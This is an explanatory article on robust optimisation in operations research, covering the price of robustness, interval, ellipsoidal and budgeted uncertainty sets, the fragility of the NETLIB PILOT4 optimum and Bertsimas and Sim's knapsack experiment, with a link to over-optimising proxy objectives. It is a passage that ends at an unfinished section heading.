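# The price of robustness in robust optimisation and its relation to over-optimising uncertain objectives

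## What robust optimisation protects, and what the protection costs

Robust optimisation is a branch of applied mathematics for making decisions before the relevant numbers are known. An electricity supplier signs contracts years before it knows the market price of power, and an engineer sizes a chemical plant from estimates of how a mixture will behave. Ordinary optimisation replaces each unknown number with its best estimate and finds the best decision for those estimates. Robust optimisation looks for a decision that stays acceptable over a range of values the numbers might take. This decision usually does somewhat worse than the ordinary one if the best estimates turn out to be right, and operations researchers call this loss the price of robustness.

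The same trade-off arises whenever people optimise an estimate of what they want. Searching hard for the option with the highest estimate tends to turn up options whose estimates are too high. Accepting a lower estimate may then sacrifice little actual value, or even increase it.

### The robust counterpart

Suppose a company must choose between plans A and B, whose earnings depend on next year's prices. At the forecast prices, A earns 100 and B earns 92. At the worst prices the company thinks worth considering, A earns 40 and B earns 80.

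The *nominal problem* is the optimisation problem with every uncertain number set to its best estimate, and here its solution is A. What counts as the best estimate varies with the application: Goerigk and Schöbel (2015), in *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization*, list measured values, most likely forecasts and average long-run conditions. The *uncertainty set*, written U, is the collection of data values against which the company wants protection. It might be a range for each price, or a short list of scenarios. Each set of prices fixes what every plan would earn, so U is equally a collection of objective functions f, where f(x) is the earnings of plan x. The *robust counterpart* is the problem of finding the plan with the best worst case over U:

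$$\max_x \; \min_{f \in U} \; f(x)$$

The formula reads from the inside out. For each plan, find the member of U under which that plan does worst, then choose the plan whose worst result is highest. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, call this worst result the "guaranteed value" of the objective. A's guaranteed value is 40 and B's is 80, so the robust counterpart picks B. (Much of the literature minimises costs and so looks for the smallest worst-case cost, which changes only the signs.)

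The same formula covers uncertain constraints if a plan's value is set to minus infinity under any f for which it breaks a constraint. Uncertainty in the constraints is often the more pressing concern in engineering. Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues (2025), in *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs*, tested five distillation columns that were the best available for the nominal data in 28 scenarios, which varied the load, feed composition and mixture thermodynamics. For each column, there were between 7 and 15 scenarios in which no control settings could meet the purity and capacity limits.

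The formula contains no probabilities. Stochastic optimisation, an older approach, gives the uncertain data a probability distribution and might require, for example, that a plan meet its constraints 99% of the time. Ben-Tal and colleagues doubt that planners can usually identify such a distribution. They also question what a 99% guarantee means to somebody who makes the decision only once, like a saver with a single pension. The robust approach avoids both difficulties, but it gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one if both are in U.

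### From Soyster to Bertsimas and Sim

Goerigk and Schöbel trace the first steps in robust optimisation to Soyster's 1973 work on linear programs, which are problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. Soyster let each column of coefficients lie anywhere in a given set and required the plan to satisfy the constraints for every possible value. This requirement is reasonable for a bridge, but a railway timetable that met it would have to keep every announced arrival time whatever happened, and would need such long buffer times that it would be useless.

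The field stayed small until the late 1990s, when Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, and El Ghaoui with colleagues, worked out which robust counterparts a computer can solve efficiently. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, credit this work, better computers and fast new algorithms for convex problems with the surge of interest that followed. Ellipsoidal uncertainty sets were popular at the time. An ellipsoid leaves out the corners of the box, where every uncertain number takes an extreme value at once, but it turns a linear program into a harder kind of problem.

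Bertsimas and Sim's 2004 paper *The Price of Robustness* named the loss in objective value that planners accept in return for protection against uncertainty. Their method limits how many coefficients in a constraint can take their worst values at once, a limit now called the budget of uncertainty. The robust counterpart of a linear program stays linear, and planners can set the limit according to how much protection they want.

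### Two quantities under one name

The phrase now refers to two quantities. The *nominal loss* is how much less the robust plan earns than the nominal plan when the best estimates are right. In the example, it is 100 − 92 = 8. The *guarantee gap* is the nominal optimum minus the robust plan's guaranteed value, or 100 − 80 = 20.

Schwientek and colleagues use the nominal loss and compute all three numbers involved: the robust design's worst case, its performance in the nominal scenario, and the nominal optimum. Kasperski and Zieliński (2019), in *Soft robust solutions to possibilistic optimization problems*, likewise measure how much a plan's cost exceeds the nominal optimum. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) includes lost performance under nominal conditions, but also counts the extra computing and the missed opportunity to gather information and adapt.

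Goerigk and Schöbel use the guarantee gap, written as the ratio of the robust plan's worst-case value to the nominal optimum. *Interwoven SDP in Primal-Dual Proximal Splitting Methods for Adjustable Robust Convex Optimisation* (2026) expresses the gap as a percentage, 100 × (worst-case cost − nominal cost) / nominal cost. On a stock-keeping problem with uncertain demand, the gap was 99.6% for two sites and 15.0% for twenty. Most of that fall reflects the set-up, because the uncertainty set had the same radius in both cases while total expected demand was ten times larger with twenty sites.

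The two quantities are equal when only the constraints are uncertain, because a plan then costs the same in every scenario. Only the constraints are uncertain in Kasperski and Zieliński's main model and in *A Fast Hybrid Primal Heuristic for Multiband Robust Capacitated Network Design* (2014). In the 2014 paper, the price of robustness is how much worse the robust counterpart's optimal value is than the original problem's. This price arises because robustness shrinks the set of permitted plans.

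They differ once the objective is uncertain, and a standard reformulation makes the difference easy to miss. As Bertsimas and colleagues point out, an uncertain objective can always be moved into the constraints. In the example, the company would maximise a new variable t, subject to f(x) ≥ t for every f in U. The new objective contains no uncertain numbers, and its optimal value is 80. Anyone who compares this value with the nominal optimum of 100 is measuring the guarantee gap, perhaps without meaning to.

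The guarantee gap has the advantage that it comes directly from the solver and cannot shrink as U grows, since the minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, whereas the nominal loss can shrink if a larger U happens to favour a plan that does better on the nominal data.

But only 8 of the gap of 20 is what the company gives up by choosing B over A. The other 12 is B's own fall from 92 to 80 when prices turn bad. It seems wrong to attribute that 12 to protection, since A would have fallen by 60. The distillation columns show how much this can matter. The most expensive robust column had a worst-case operating cost of 0.945, on a scale where the nominal designs ranged from 0.902 to 1.0. With its controls reset for nominal conditions, its operating cost was 0.902, the same as the best nominal design's. The nominal loss was therefore zero, while the guarantee gap was nearly 5%. From here on,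 *price of robustness* means the nominal loss.

A planner can also limit the price of robustness in advance. Under *light robustness*, which Kasperski and Zieliński build on, the planner sets a tolerance for how far cost may rise above the nominal optimum. The optimiser then picks the plan within that tolerance that violates the uncertain constraints least. In the example, a company willing to give up 10 could take B, but one willing to give up only 5 would have to stay with A.

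### The nominal objective as a proxy

The company can calculate what each plan earns at forecast prices, but it wants high earnings at the prices that will actually hold. The forecast earnings are a *proxy objective*, the estimated or measured quantity that a decision-maker optimises. The *true objective* is what the decision-maker wants and knows only through the proxy. Similarly, a school that aims at test scores uses them as a proxy for learning, and a developer who trains a language model against a reward model uses a second model's scores for answers as a proxy for human preference.

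Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One reason is that an option can rank first either because it is good or because the measure overrates it, and a wider search gives more chances to find an overrated option. The optimizer's curse is the statistical version of this effect. *Over-optimisation* means optimising such a measure, a proxy for the true objective, past the point where the true objective starts to fall.

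Robust optimisation connects with this through U. If the company drew U well, the true objective, f\*, is one of its members. Nobody knows which one. Write $x_N$ for the nominal plan and $x_R$ for the robust plan. Then two lines give a guarantee:

$$f^*(x_R) \;\ge\; \min_{f \in U} f(x_R) \quad \text{because } f^* \text{ is in } U,$$

$$\min_{f \in U} f(x_R) \;\ge\; \min_{f \in U} f(x_N) \quad \text{because } x_R \text{ has the best worst case.}$$

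In the example, B will truly earn at least 80, while A might earn only 40. This holds for any error inside U, so it requires no probabilities and no other assumption about how the proxy goes wrong.

It does not follow that B will truly earn more than A. The chain of inequalities ends at A's *worst* value, and A's true value may be far higher. Suppose U contains the forecast, a slump and a boom:

| True objective | Plan A | Plan B | B minus A |
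|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast prices | 100 | 92 | −8 |
| Slump | 40 | 80 | +40 |
| Boom | 115 | 95 | −20 |

The price of robustness is 8 whichever row comes true, because it is measured on the proxy. On the true objective, choosing B may gain 40 or lose 20. Deciding whether B is the better bet requires the probabilities that the robust approach is designed to avoid. If only the forecast and the slump were possible, B would have higher expected earnings once the chance of a slump exceeded one in six.

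The protection also depends on f\* being in U. Ben-Tal and colleagues explicitly assume that the decision-maker is responsible for the consequences only when the actual data fall inside the set. If prices collapsed beyond anything in U, B might earn 10. Enlarging U would extend the protection, but it would also bring in more unlikely and extreme cases, and guarding against them generally means giving up more.

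### Gains and losses on data the planner did not use

Goerigk and Schöbel regard the usual calculation of the price of robustness as rather pessimistic because it compares the robust plan with a nominal plan under nominal conditions, which may never occur when the data are uncertain. If they don't, the robust plan may save money, and the nominal plan may not even be feasible.

An investment example in Bertsimas and colleagues' survey supports them. They split money among ten stock and bond indices, using 300 months of past returns, and traded expected return against the probability of a loss. When future returns matched the historical record, the exact solutions to this problem did best, but they lowered the probability of a loss by at most about 2 to 3 percentage points compared with the robust portfolios. They then multiplied every return by a random factor between 0.98 and 1.02. At every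 level of return they tried, at least one robust portfolio beat the exact solution. No single uncertainty set did best at every level, and the result comes from one random trial, though they call it typical.

In a contrasting case from electricity planning, *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026) examines how local bodies in California that buy power for their residents should invest in solar, wind and batteries up to 2035 under uncertain market prices. The study reports a price of robustness of about 15% at the highest levels of protection, which is a guarantee gap. Its cost figures also suggest a nominal loss of roughly 12%. At forecast prices, the unprotected portfolio cost 5.2 billion dollars, while one protected against adverse moves in 40% of the uncertain prices cost 5.8 billion.

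The study then ran the fixed portfolios through 157 price paths, most of them synthetic. The unprotected portfolio cost 4.9 billion dollars on average and the protected one 5.6 billion. In the most expensive 5% of cases the averages were 5.3 and 5.8 billion. Protection lost money in ordinary futures and in bad ones. (Three of the unprotected portfolio's runs hit a time limit and dropped out. That is too few to matter for the overall average, though it could shift the figure for the worst 5%.)

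The two-line guarantee still holds, because it concerns the worst member of U. The way the study built U probably explains much of the result. For each hour, the study took the differences between the central price forecast and two extreme forecasts, and applied every difference in the harmful direction, so import prices could only rise and export prices could only fall. U therefore included price paths worse than any of the forecasts used to build it, while the test paths stayed roughly within the range of those forecasts. Even under the harsher prices in U, protected capacity had only a small advantage, and the gap in total cost between protected and unprotected capacity narrowed as the study allowed more prices to worsen.

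## A linear program whose optimal plan fails under 0.1% data errors

Protection worsened the Californian power portfolio's objective value by about 12%, and its benefits in the tests never made up for that loss. In a well-known set of linear programs, however, protection against small data errors worsened the objective value by less than 1%, and without it some optimal plans violated their constraints by wide margins.

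The programs come from NETLIB, a public collection that developers use to test solvers. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) computes optimal plans for 90 of them and examines how small data errors would affect each plan. Its opening example is one constraint of PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints.

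### The arithmetic of constraint 372

Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of 28 variables to be at least 23.387. In the optimal plan, 20 of those variables are zero. The other eight contribute as follows:

| Variable | Coefficient | Value in the plan | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x880 | 1 | 104,958.3 | 104,958.3 |
| x827 | −8.598819 | 6,240.5 | −53,660.8 |
| x870 | −1.712592 | 14,250.0 | −24,404.4 |
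| x871 | −0.401597 | 25,910.0 | −10,405.4 |
| x828 | −1.88789 | 3,624.6 | −6,842.9 |
| x849 | −0.031883 | 174,397.0 | −5,560.3 |
| x826 | −15.79081 | 255.6 | −4,036.3 |
| x829 | −1.362417 | 18.2 | −24.8 |
| **Total** | | | **23.4** |

One positive term of about 105,000 cancels against seven negative terms, and what remains is exactly the requirement.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call coefficients like −15.79081 "ugly reals". They presume that such numbers describe technological processes or devices, and that nobody knows them to more than three or four digits. They treat the 1 in front of x880 as exact, because it probably reflects the structure of the model. Suppose, then, that each of the seven ugly coefficients could be wrong by 0.1%. In the worst case all seven are slightly more negative than the data indicate, and the negative terms grow by

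$$0.001 \times 104{,}934.9 \approx 104.9.$$

The left-hand side drops from 23.4 to about −81.5. The shortfall of 104.9 is roughly 450% of the requirement. (A 2002 survey by Ben-Tal and colleagues prints the error as 0.01%, but an error of that size would give a shortfall of only 10.5.)

Because the seven errors may not all point the same way, the study also tested the plan against 1,000 random sets of errors, with each error drawn independently and uniformly between −0.1% and +0.1%. The plan violated the constraint with probability 0.50, and by more than 150% of the requirement with probability 0.18. The mean violation was 125%.

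These figures follow from the table. The plan meets the constraint with nothing to spare, so symmetric errors break it half the time, however small they are. The size of the violation depends on the products. A uniform error of up to 0.1% on each product gives the total a standard deviation of about 35, which is 150% of 23.4. The total falls by more than that a little under a fifth of the time. The 125% must be an average over the failing draws only, because counting the other half as zero would lower it to about 60%.

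### Why the optimum is fragile

Two features of the plan together make it fail. The first is that it has no margin for error. A linear program that has an optimum generally has one at a corner of the permitted region, where many constraints hold with equality. The solver uses up any slack that could improve the objective value, since keeping it has no benefit under the nominal data.

The second is the cancellation. The nominal problem does not penalise a plan for balancing 104,958 against 104,935, as long as the difference satisfies the constraint. A plan that reached the same total with products in the hundreds would be a thousand times less sensitive to data errors, but a solver working on nominal data would never accept a worse objective value to get it.

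Delage's *A short introduction to robust optimization* gives a smaller example in which both features are easy to see. A company makes drugs from an active agent that it extracts from raw materials. The optimal plan buys 438 kg of one material, extracts 8.78 g of the agent and puts all of it into 17,552 packs. Revenue is about \$108,800 and spending is \$100,000, the whole budget, so profit is \$8,820. If the material yields 2% less than estimated, the company can make only 17,201 packs and its profit falls by 22%, because profit is a small difference between two large amounts.

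Delage's robust plan switches to another raw material, whose yield the company knows to within 0.5%, rather than just buying a little extra of the same one. The plan guarantees a profit of \$8,295, and the price of robustness is 6%.

### Two robust counterparts of one constraint

Take a single constraint in which the plan x must satisfy $\sum_j a_j x_j \ge b$. Write $\bar a_j$ for the estimate of each coefficient and $\delta_j$ for the largest error considered, which in PILOT4 is 0.1% of $\bar a_j$ in absolute value. The true coefficient is $a_j = \bar a_j + \delta_j z_j$, where $z_j$ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The left-hand side then splits into a known part and an error:

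$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j + \sum_j z_j \delta_j x_j \;\ge\; b.$$

Robustness requires this to hold for every z in the uncertainty set, so the task is to find the most negative value of the second sum.

**Interval uncertainty.** If each $z_j$ can take any value between −1 and 1 regardless of the others, the worst choice is −1 where $x_j$ is positive and +1 where it is negative. Every term then subtracts its full deviation:

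$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j - \sum_j \delta_j |x_j| \;\ge\; b.$$

This model goes back to Soyster. It remains a linear program, because a new variable $y_j$ with $-y_j \le x_j \le y_j$ can replace the absolute value. For the nominal plan in PILOT4, the second sum is 104.9, as computed above.

**Ellipsoidal uncertainty.** Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, consider Soyster's model extremely conservative and prefer ellipsoids. In the simplest version, the errors must satisfy $\sum_j z_j^2 \le \Omega^2$, where the planner chooses the safety parameter Ω. One error can be large only if the others are small. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error sum can then fall no lower than −Ω times the root of the summed squares, and some z in the set reaches that value. The robust constraint is

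$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j - \Omega \sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2 x_j^2} \;\ge\; b.$$

The square root makes this a conic quadratic problem, and modern algorithms can solve large ones.

What the planner gets in return is a probability. Suppose the $z_j$ are independent, have mean zero and stay between −1 and 1. For any s, the average of $e^{s z_j}$ is then at most $e^{s^2/2}$. Write $c_j = \delta_j x_j$ and $C = \sum_j c_j^2$. For any positive λ, Markov's inequality gives

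$$\Pr\Big(\sum_j c_j z_j < -\Omega\sqrt{C}\Big) \;\le\; e^{-\lambda\Omega\sqrt{C} + \lambda^2 C/2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \Omega/\sqrt{C}$, where it equals $e^{-\Omega^2/2}$. A plan that satisfies the ellipsoidal constraint therefore violates the true one with probability at most $e^{-\Omega^2/2}$. This bound is about 1.1% for $\Omega = 3$ and less than one in a million for $\Omega = 5.3$. Ben-Tal and colleagues give the same bound for normally distributed errors, with standard deviations in place of the $\delta_j$. They warn against relying on it without strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and that extreme ones are rare.

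How much the ellipsoid saves depends on the number of terms. With 100 terms that each contribute a deviation of 1, the interval version needs a margin of 100, while the ellipsoidal version with Ω = 3 needs 30. But at the nominal plan, constraint 372 has only seven uncertain terms, and one of them accounts for half the total deviation. The square root of the summed squares is 60.6, so Ω = 3 would require a margin of 182, well above the 104.9 that covers every error within the intervals. For constraints like this one, a planner who believes the interval limits should impose them as well and protect only against errors that lie in both sets.

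Both versions guard against every data set in U at once, and the result is usually no worse than if the planner knew the data in advance and faced the worst data set. In the same paper, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proved that this holds when the permitted plans are bounded and the errors in each constraint can vary separately from those in the others. They show why the second condition is needed with a small example in which two constraints have coefficients that must add up to 2. A planner who knew the coefficients could always satisfy both constraints, but no single plan works for every possible pair of values, so a planner who must commit beforehand has no solution.

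### Ninety problems

Ben-Tal and colleagues' survey describes a two-stage study of the 90 NETLIB problems. The researchers treated all equality constraints as exact. In the inequalities, they treated a coefficient as exact if it was a simple fraction with a denominator of at most 100, and as uncertain otherwise. In the first stage, they solved each problem with CPLEX, a commercial solver, and applied random errors of 0.01% to the uncertain coefficients. In the second, they solved the interval and ellipsoidal robust counterparts of the problems whose optimal plans had failed badly, and compared objective values.

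At errors of 0.01%, the plans for 13 of the 90 problems violated some constraint by 50% or more of its right-hand side. The study's table, which Delage reproduces, also covers larger errors. These are some of its entries for the largest violation in each problem:

| Problem | 0.01% error | 0.1% error | 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PILOT4 | 210,000% | 2,100,000% | 21,000,000% |
| PILOTWE | 12,200% | 122,000% | 1,220,000% |
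| D2Q06C | 1,150% | 11,500% | 115,000% |
| SHARE1B | 257% | 2,570% | 25,700% |
| 25FV47 | 16% | 162% | 1,620% |

Seven problems have violations above 100% in the first column of the full table, though the later book by Ben-Tal and colleagues gives the number as six. Violations grow in proportion to the errors, as the arithmetic of constraint 372 suggests. The number of problems with an unreliable constraint grows much more slowly, from 19 at 0.01% error to 22 at 0.1% and 27 at 1%, so most of the 90 optimal plans were fairly safe even at the largest error. At 0.01% error, the violation of constraint 372 could reach only 45%, so the 210,000% violation in the same problem must come from another constraint.

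Ben-Tal and colleagues report that at 0.1% uncertainty, the price of robustness was below 1% of the objective value in every problem. The interval and ellipsoidal versions gave similar results, perhaps because many of the constraints that mattered had only a few large terms, as constraint 372 does. Bertsimas and Sim later solved PILOT4 again with a budget of uncertainty.

With so low a price of robustness, the plan that risked enormous violations had almost no advantage in the objective over the robust plan. The robust counterpart subtracts a margin proportional to the size of the products, so it favours plans with less cancellation, and evidently some such plans were within 1% of the optimum.

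The price of robustness may not stay small as the errors grow. For small errors, it is roughly the required margin multiplied by the constraint's shadow price, which is the objective value lost for each extra unit the constraint requires. If the plan stays the same, errors ten times as large require ten times the margin. Rearranging the plan can reduce this, but beyond some point no plan may satisfy every constraint. The 2002 survey calls protection "basically costless" only when the uncertainty is not too large, and in Delage's drug company example, with errors of up to 2%, the price is already 6%.

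In other problems, guarding against even 0.1% errors can make the nominal objective much worse. The survey by Ben-Tal and colleagues includes an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses a weight for each ring so that the signal has a strength between 0.9 and 1 inside a narrow beam and is as weak as possible well outside it. The nominal design keeps the stray signal down to 0.018, but when the builder sets each weight with a random error of up to 0.1%, the stray signal is between 97 and 536, and the antenna is useless. The ellipsoidal design has a stray signal of 0.065 without errors and at most 0.0657 with them. The interval design has a stray signal of 0.110. Protection was obviously worthwhile here, even though it made the nominal objective roughly three to six times worse.

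### What the assumed errors leave open

Nobody measured the errors in the NETLIB data. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski inferred them from the look of the coefficients, and a number with six decimals may be a rough measurement or an exact conversion factor. Constraint 372 contains the coefficient −0.946049 twice. If both come from one underlying constant, their errors would move together, whereas the random test drew each error separately. (Both variables are zero in the optimal plan, so this particular pair does no harm.)

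The study had to treat equalities as exact, because almost no plan can satisfy an equality for a whole range of coefficients. But equalities have measured coefficients too, so the study may understate how often optimal plans fail.

A shortfall of 104.9 is 450% of 23.4, but only 0.1% of the 104,958 on the positive side. If the constraint balanced a material's supply against its use, the plan would run short by about a thousandth of the flow, and a manager might produce slightly less. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski have in mind cases where a shortfall is not allowed. A chemical plant, for example, cannot recombine more of a component than the previous stage has produced. Nemirovski's *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (2012) says that planners traditionally ignore errors of 0.1% or less in the hope that small adjustments will be enough. But according to *Robust linear Optimization*, part of the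 software company MOSEK's documentation, there is often no evident small adjustment, and sometimes the whole plan has to change. The NETLIB study does not show whether small adjustments would have been enough for its own problems, because it did not try to repair the failed plans or put a cost on the shortfalls.

A subtler problem is that the random test scattered the true coefficients evenly around the nominal ones, whereas in measurement the true coefficient is fixed and the nominal one scatters around it. A solver that chooses among many activities will tend to rely on those whose measured coefficients happen to be too favourable, which probably raises the chance of violating a tight constraint above one half. Ben-Tal and colleagues recognise that a planner needs the distribution of the true data given the nominal data, but doubt that such a distribution exists for a single problem like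 PILOT4.

These doubts apply less to the finding about the price of robustness. If the coefficients were exact, a planner who protected against 0.1% errors would have lost less than 1% of the objective value.

### Over-optimisation through the constraints

In this analysis, the errors in PILOT4 are in the constraints, not the objective, so the solver is wrong only about which plans will work. If breaking a constraint makes a plan worthless, the stated objective matches the true one only for plans that work. The nominal problem is therefore a proxy that is accurate except near the boundary of the permitted region, where the solver's optimal plan lies.

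The same holds when a shortfall only incurs a penalty. Suppose each unit of shortfall in a constraint incurs a penalty of p, and each unit of margin lowers the nominal objective value by λ. An extra unit of margin reduces the expected shortfall by roughly the probability that the constraint fails. At the nominal optimum that probability is one half, so the first unit of margin reduces the expected penalty by roughly p/2 and the nominal objective value by λ. If p is more than twice λ, adding margin improves the true objective until the probability of failure falls to λ/p. Raising the nominal objective above its value at that point is over-optimisation, even though every number in the objective is correct.

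## A knapsack with uncertain weights: choosing how much protection to have

If adding margin to a constraint helps only up to a point, a planner needs a way to choose how much to add. The interval model allows only one amount, enough to cover every coefficient taking its worst value at once. With 200 independent coefficients, that is less likely than 200 coins all landing heads. The ellipsoidal model lets the planner adjust the margin but makes the program nonlinear, and therefore harder to solve when some decisions are all-or-nothing.

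Bertsimas and Sim's method in *The Price of Robustness* has an adjustable level of protection and keeps linear problems linear. One of their test cases is a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight fits within a capacity. The values are known exactly but the weights are estimates, so the uncertainty is again in a constraint.

### The protection function

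Let $x_j$ be 1 if item j goes into the knapsack and 0 if it stays out. As before, $\bar a_j$ is the estimated weight, $\delta_j$ is the largest error considered, and the true weight is $\bar a_j + \delta_j z_j$ with $z_j$ between −1 and 1. The planner picks a budget of uncertainty Γ between 0 and n, the number of uncertain weights. The *protection function* β(x, Γ) is the most by which the load can exceed its estimated weight when at most Γ of the weights take their worst values. The robust constraint sets this amount aside:

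$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j + \beta(x,\Gamma) \;\le\; b.$$

Suppose a load has four items whose weights can deviate by 3, 2, 2 and 1 kg. In the worst case, the weights that increase are those with the largest deviations. If Γ is not a whole number, one further weight increases by the fractional part of Γ times its deviation.

| Γ | Worst case | Protection (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no weight deviates | 0 |
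| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 + 2 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 3 + 2 + half of 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 | 8 |

At Γ = 0 this is the nominal problem, and at Γ = 4 it is the interval model.

A solver cannot use the table directly, because the largest deviations depend on which items it packs. But for any given load, with $d_j = \delta_j x_j$, the protection is the optimal value of a small linear program:

$$\beta(x,\Gamma) = \max_z \sum_j d_j z_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j z_j \le \Gamma, \;\; 0 \le z_j \le 1.$$

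Putting this program into the constraint would leave a maximisation inside it and products of the unknowns $x_j$ and $z_j$. Linear programming duality removes both. Every such maximisation has a companion minimisation, its dual, with the same optimal value:

$$\beta(x,\Gamma) = \min_{p,q} \; \Gamma p + \sum_j q_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad p + q_j \ge d_j, \;\; p, q_j \ge 0.$$

p works like a threshold, and $q_j$ is the part of item j's deviation above it. In the example with Γ = 2.5, a threshold of 2 leaves an excess of 1 on the first item, so the total is 2.5 × 2 + 1 = 6, as in the table. Thresholds of 1 and 3 give 6.5 and 7.5.

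Any p and q that meet the conditions give a total at least as large as β. If the constraint holds with that total, it also holds with β, so the minimisation can go and the solver can choose p and q together with the load:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x,p,q} \;\; & \sum_j c_j x_j \\
\text{subject to} \;\; & \sum_j \bar a_j x_j + \Gamma p + \sum_j q_j \le b, \\
& p + q_j \ge \delta_j x_j \;\text{ for every } j, \\
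& p, q_j \ge 0, \quad x_j \in \{0,1\},
\end{aligned}$$

where $c_j$ is the value of item j. Bertsimas and colleagues give the version for ordinary linear programs, in which variables can be fractional or negative and $|x_j|$ replaces $x_j$ in the second line. Protecting a constraint adds n + 1 variables and about as many constraints, all of them linear.

All-or-nothing problems with uncertain costs are easier still. With p fixed, each item's cost rises by any amount by which its deviation exceeds p, which gives an ordinary problem with new costs. The best p is always zero or one of the deviations, so solving at most n + 1 ordinary problems gives the robust solution.

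### From a budget to a probability

If at most Γ weights differ from their estimates, the load is certain to fit. In practice nearly all of them will differ slightly, and the load can still fit because some errors offset others. Bertsimas and Sim bounded the probability that the load does not fit.

Suppose the $z_j$ are independent with mean zero, and Γ is a whole number. Let S be the set of the Γ largest deviations and $d^*$ the smallest deviation in S. The load can exceed the capacity only if the errors add up to more than the margin:

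$$\sum_j d_j z_j > \sum_{j \in S} d_j.$$

Moving the terms in S to the right-hand side gives

$$\sum_{j \notin S} d_j z_j \;>\; \sum_{j \in S} d_j (1 - z_j) \;\ge\; d^* \sum_{j \in S} (1 - z_j),$$

because every $1 - z_j$ is at least zero and every $d_j$ in S is at least $d^*$. Dividing by $d^*$ and rearranging leaves

$$\sum_j w_j z_j > \Gamma,$$

where $w_j$ is 1 for items in S and $d_j/d^*$, which is at most 1, for the others. The exponential argument behind the ellipsoidal bound now applies. For any positive λ, the probability of this event is at most $e^{-\lambda\Gamma + \lambda^2 n/2}$. The best choice is λ = Γ/n, so

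$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \;\le\; e^{-\Gamma^2/2n}.$$

Setting $\Gamma = \sqrt{2n\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$ is enough to keep the risk at or below ε. This budget grows like √n because independent errors partly cancel, so the typical size of their sum grows like √n, while the worst case grows like n.

If the errors are also symmetric, so that each is as likely to be above zero as below it by the same amount, a tighter bound holds. Poss (2013), in *Robust combinatorial optimization with cost uncertainty*, states it as

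$$B(n,\Gamma) = \frac{1}{2^n}\Big[(1-\mu)\binom{n}{\lfloor \nu \rfloor} + \sum_{l=\lfloor \nu \rfloor+1}^{n} \binom{n}{l}\Big], \qquad \nu = \frac{\Gamma+n}{2}, \;\; \mu = \nu - \lfloor \nu \rfloor.$$

When ν is a whole number, this is the chance that n fair coins, each scoring +1 or −1, total at least Γ. The factor 1 − μ interpolates between whole numbers. For n = 100 and n = 2,000, Bertsimas and Sim found the tighter bound to be about a tenth of the simple one. It gives these budgets for a risk of 1%:

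| Uncertain coefficients | Γ needed | Share of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% |

With 200 coefficients, the simple bound would give a budget of 42.9. With only five, full protection would be needed whichever bound was used. If the five deviations are equal and each error is equally likely to be at either extreme, all five errors are at their worst once in 32 times, so any budget below 5 has at least a 3% risk of failing.

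The budgeted set keeps the program linear, but it can require more margin than the ellipsoid cut off at the interval limits, and never less, because it contains that set when both guarantee the same risk. Iancu's *Introduction to Robust Optimization* (2024) compares the sets on 199 risky assets and cash that returns 5%. The interval model puts everything in cash. At a risk of 0.5%, the budgeted set guarantees a return of 10% and the cut-off ellipsoid guarantees 12%.

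### The 200-item experiment

Bertsimas and Sim's knapsack problem has 200 items to choose from. The 0.57% risk bound in the middle row corresponds to a Γ of about 37.

| Protection | Value of the load | Loss in value | Bound on the risk of overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,592 | – | – |
| Partial | 5,506 | 1.54% | 0.57% |
| Full | 5,283 | 5.5% | 0 |

The unprotected load presumably fills the knapsack almost exactly, so symmetric errors in the weights would overload it about half the time. Partial protection nearly eliminates this risk and reduces the value by 1.54%. The loss is probably so small because the items left out to create spare capacity are among those with the least value for their weight.

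Whether either level of protection is worthwhile depends on the loss an overload would cause. Partial protection gives up 86 units of value and lowers the risk by about 49 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if an overload would lose more than about 174 units, or 3% of the load's value. Full protection gives up another 223 units to remove a remaining risk of at most 0.57%, which is worthwhile only if an overload would lose at least 39,000 units, seven times the value of the whole load. Partial protection is enough for a shipper who would only have to leave a few items behind, but full protection may be worthwhile if an overload could sink the ship.

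### Constraints with only a few large terms

In PILOT4, the linear program whose optimal plan failed under 0.1% errors, the budget is much less useful. Bertsimas and Sim solved it with errors of 2%. Full protection worsened the objective value by 7.11%, and partial protection worsened it by nearly as much.

No constraint in PILOT4 has more than 29 uncertain coefficients, and constraint 372 suggests why a budget helps so little there. If its 27 ugly coefficients are all uncertain, a 1% risk requires a Γ of about 13. But only seven of them multiply a variable that is above zero in the nominal plan, so a budget of 13 protects that plan fully. Smaller budgets also come close to full protection, because the three largest products make up 84% of the total deviation. Setting Γ at 3 would reduce the margin by only a sixth and lose most of the guarantee.

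The mismatch between 27 coefficients and seven active ones points to a weakness in the method. The bound counts every uncertain coefficient, but only those the plan uses matter. Poss shows that this can make network problems far too conservative. Suppose a route uses 100 of a network's 10,000 links. For a 1% risk, the simple bound sets Γ at 303, which is more than the number of links in the route. Any such route therefore gets full protection, even though a Γ of about 30 would be enough.

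Poss therefore lets the budget depend on the solution, replacing n in the formula with the number of items chosen. The risk bound still holds because it applies to each solution separately. On the knapsack problem, this change reduced the price of robustness by 18% on average, with little extra computing time. In two network problems with uncertain costs, it lowered the guaranteed cost by anywhere from under 1% to 40%. Part of this reduction comes from guarding against fewer bad cases rather than from finding better routes.

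### When errors move together

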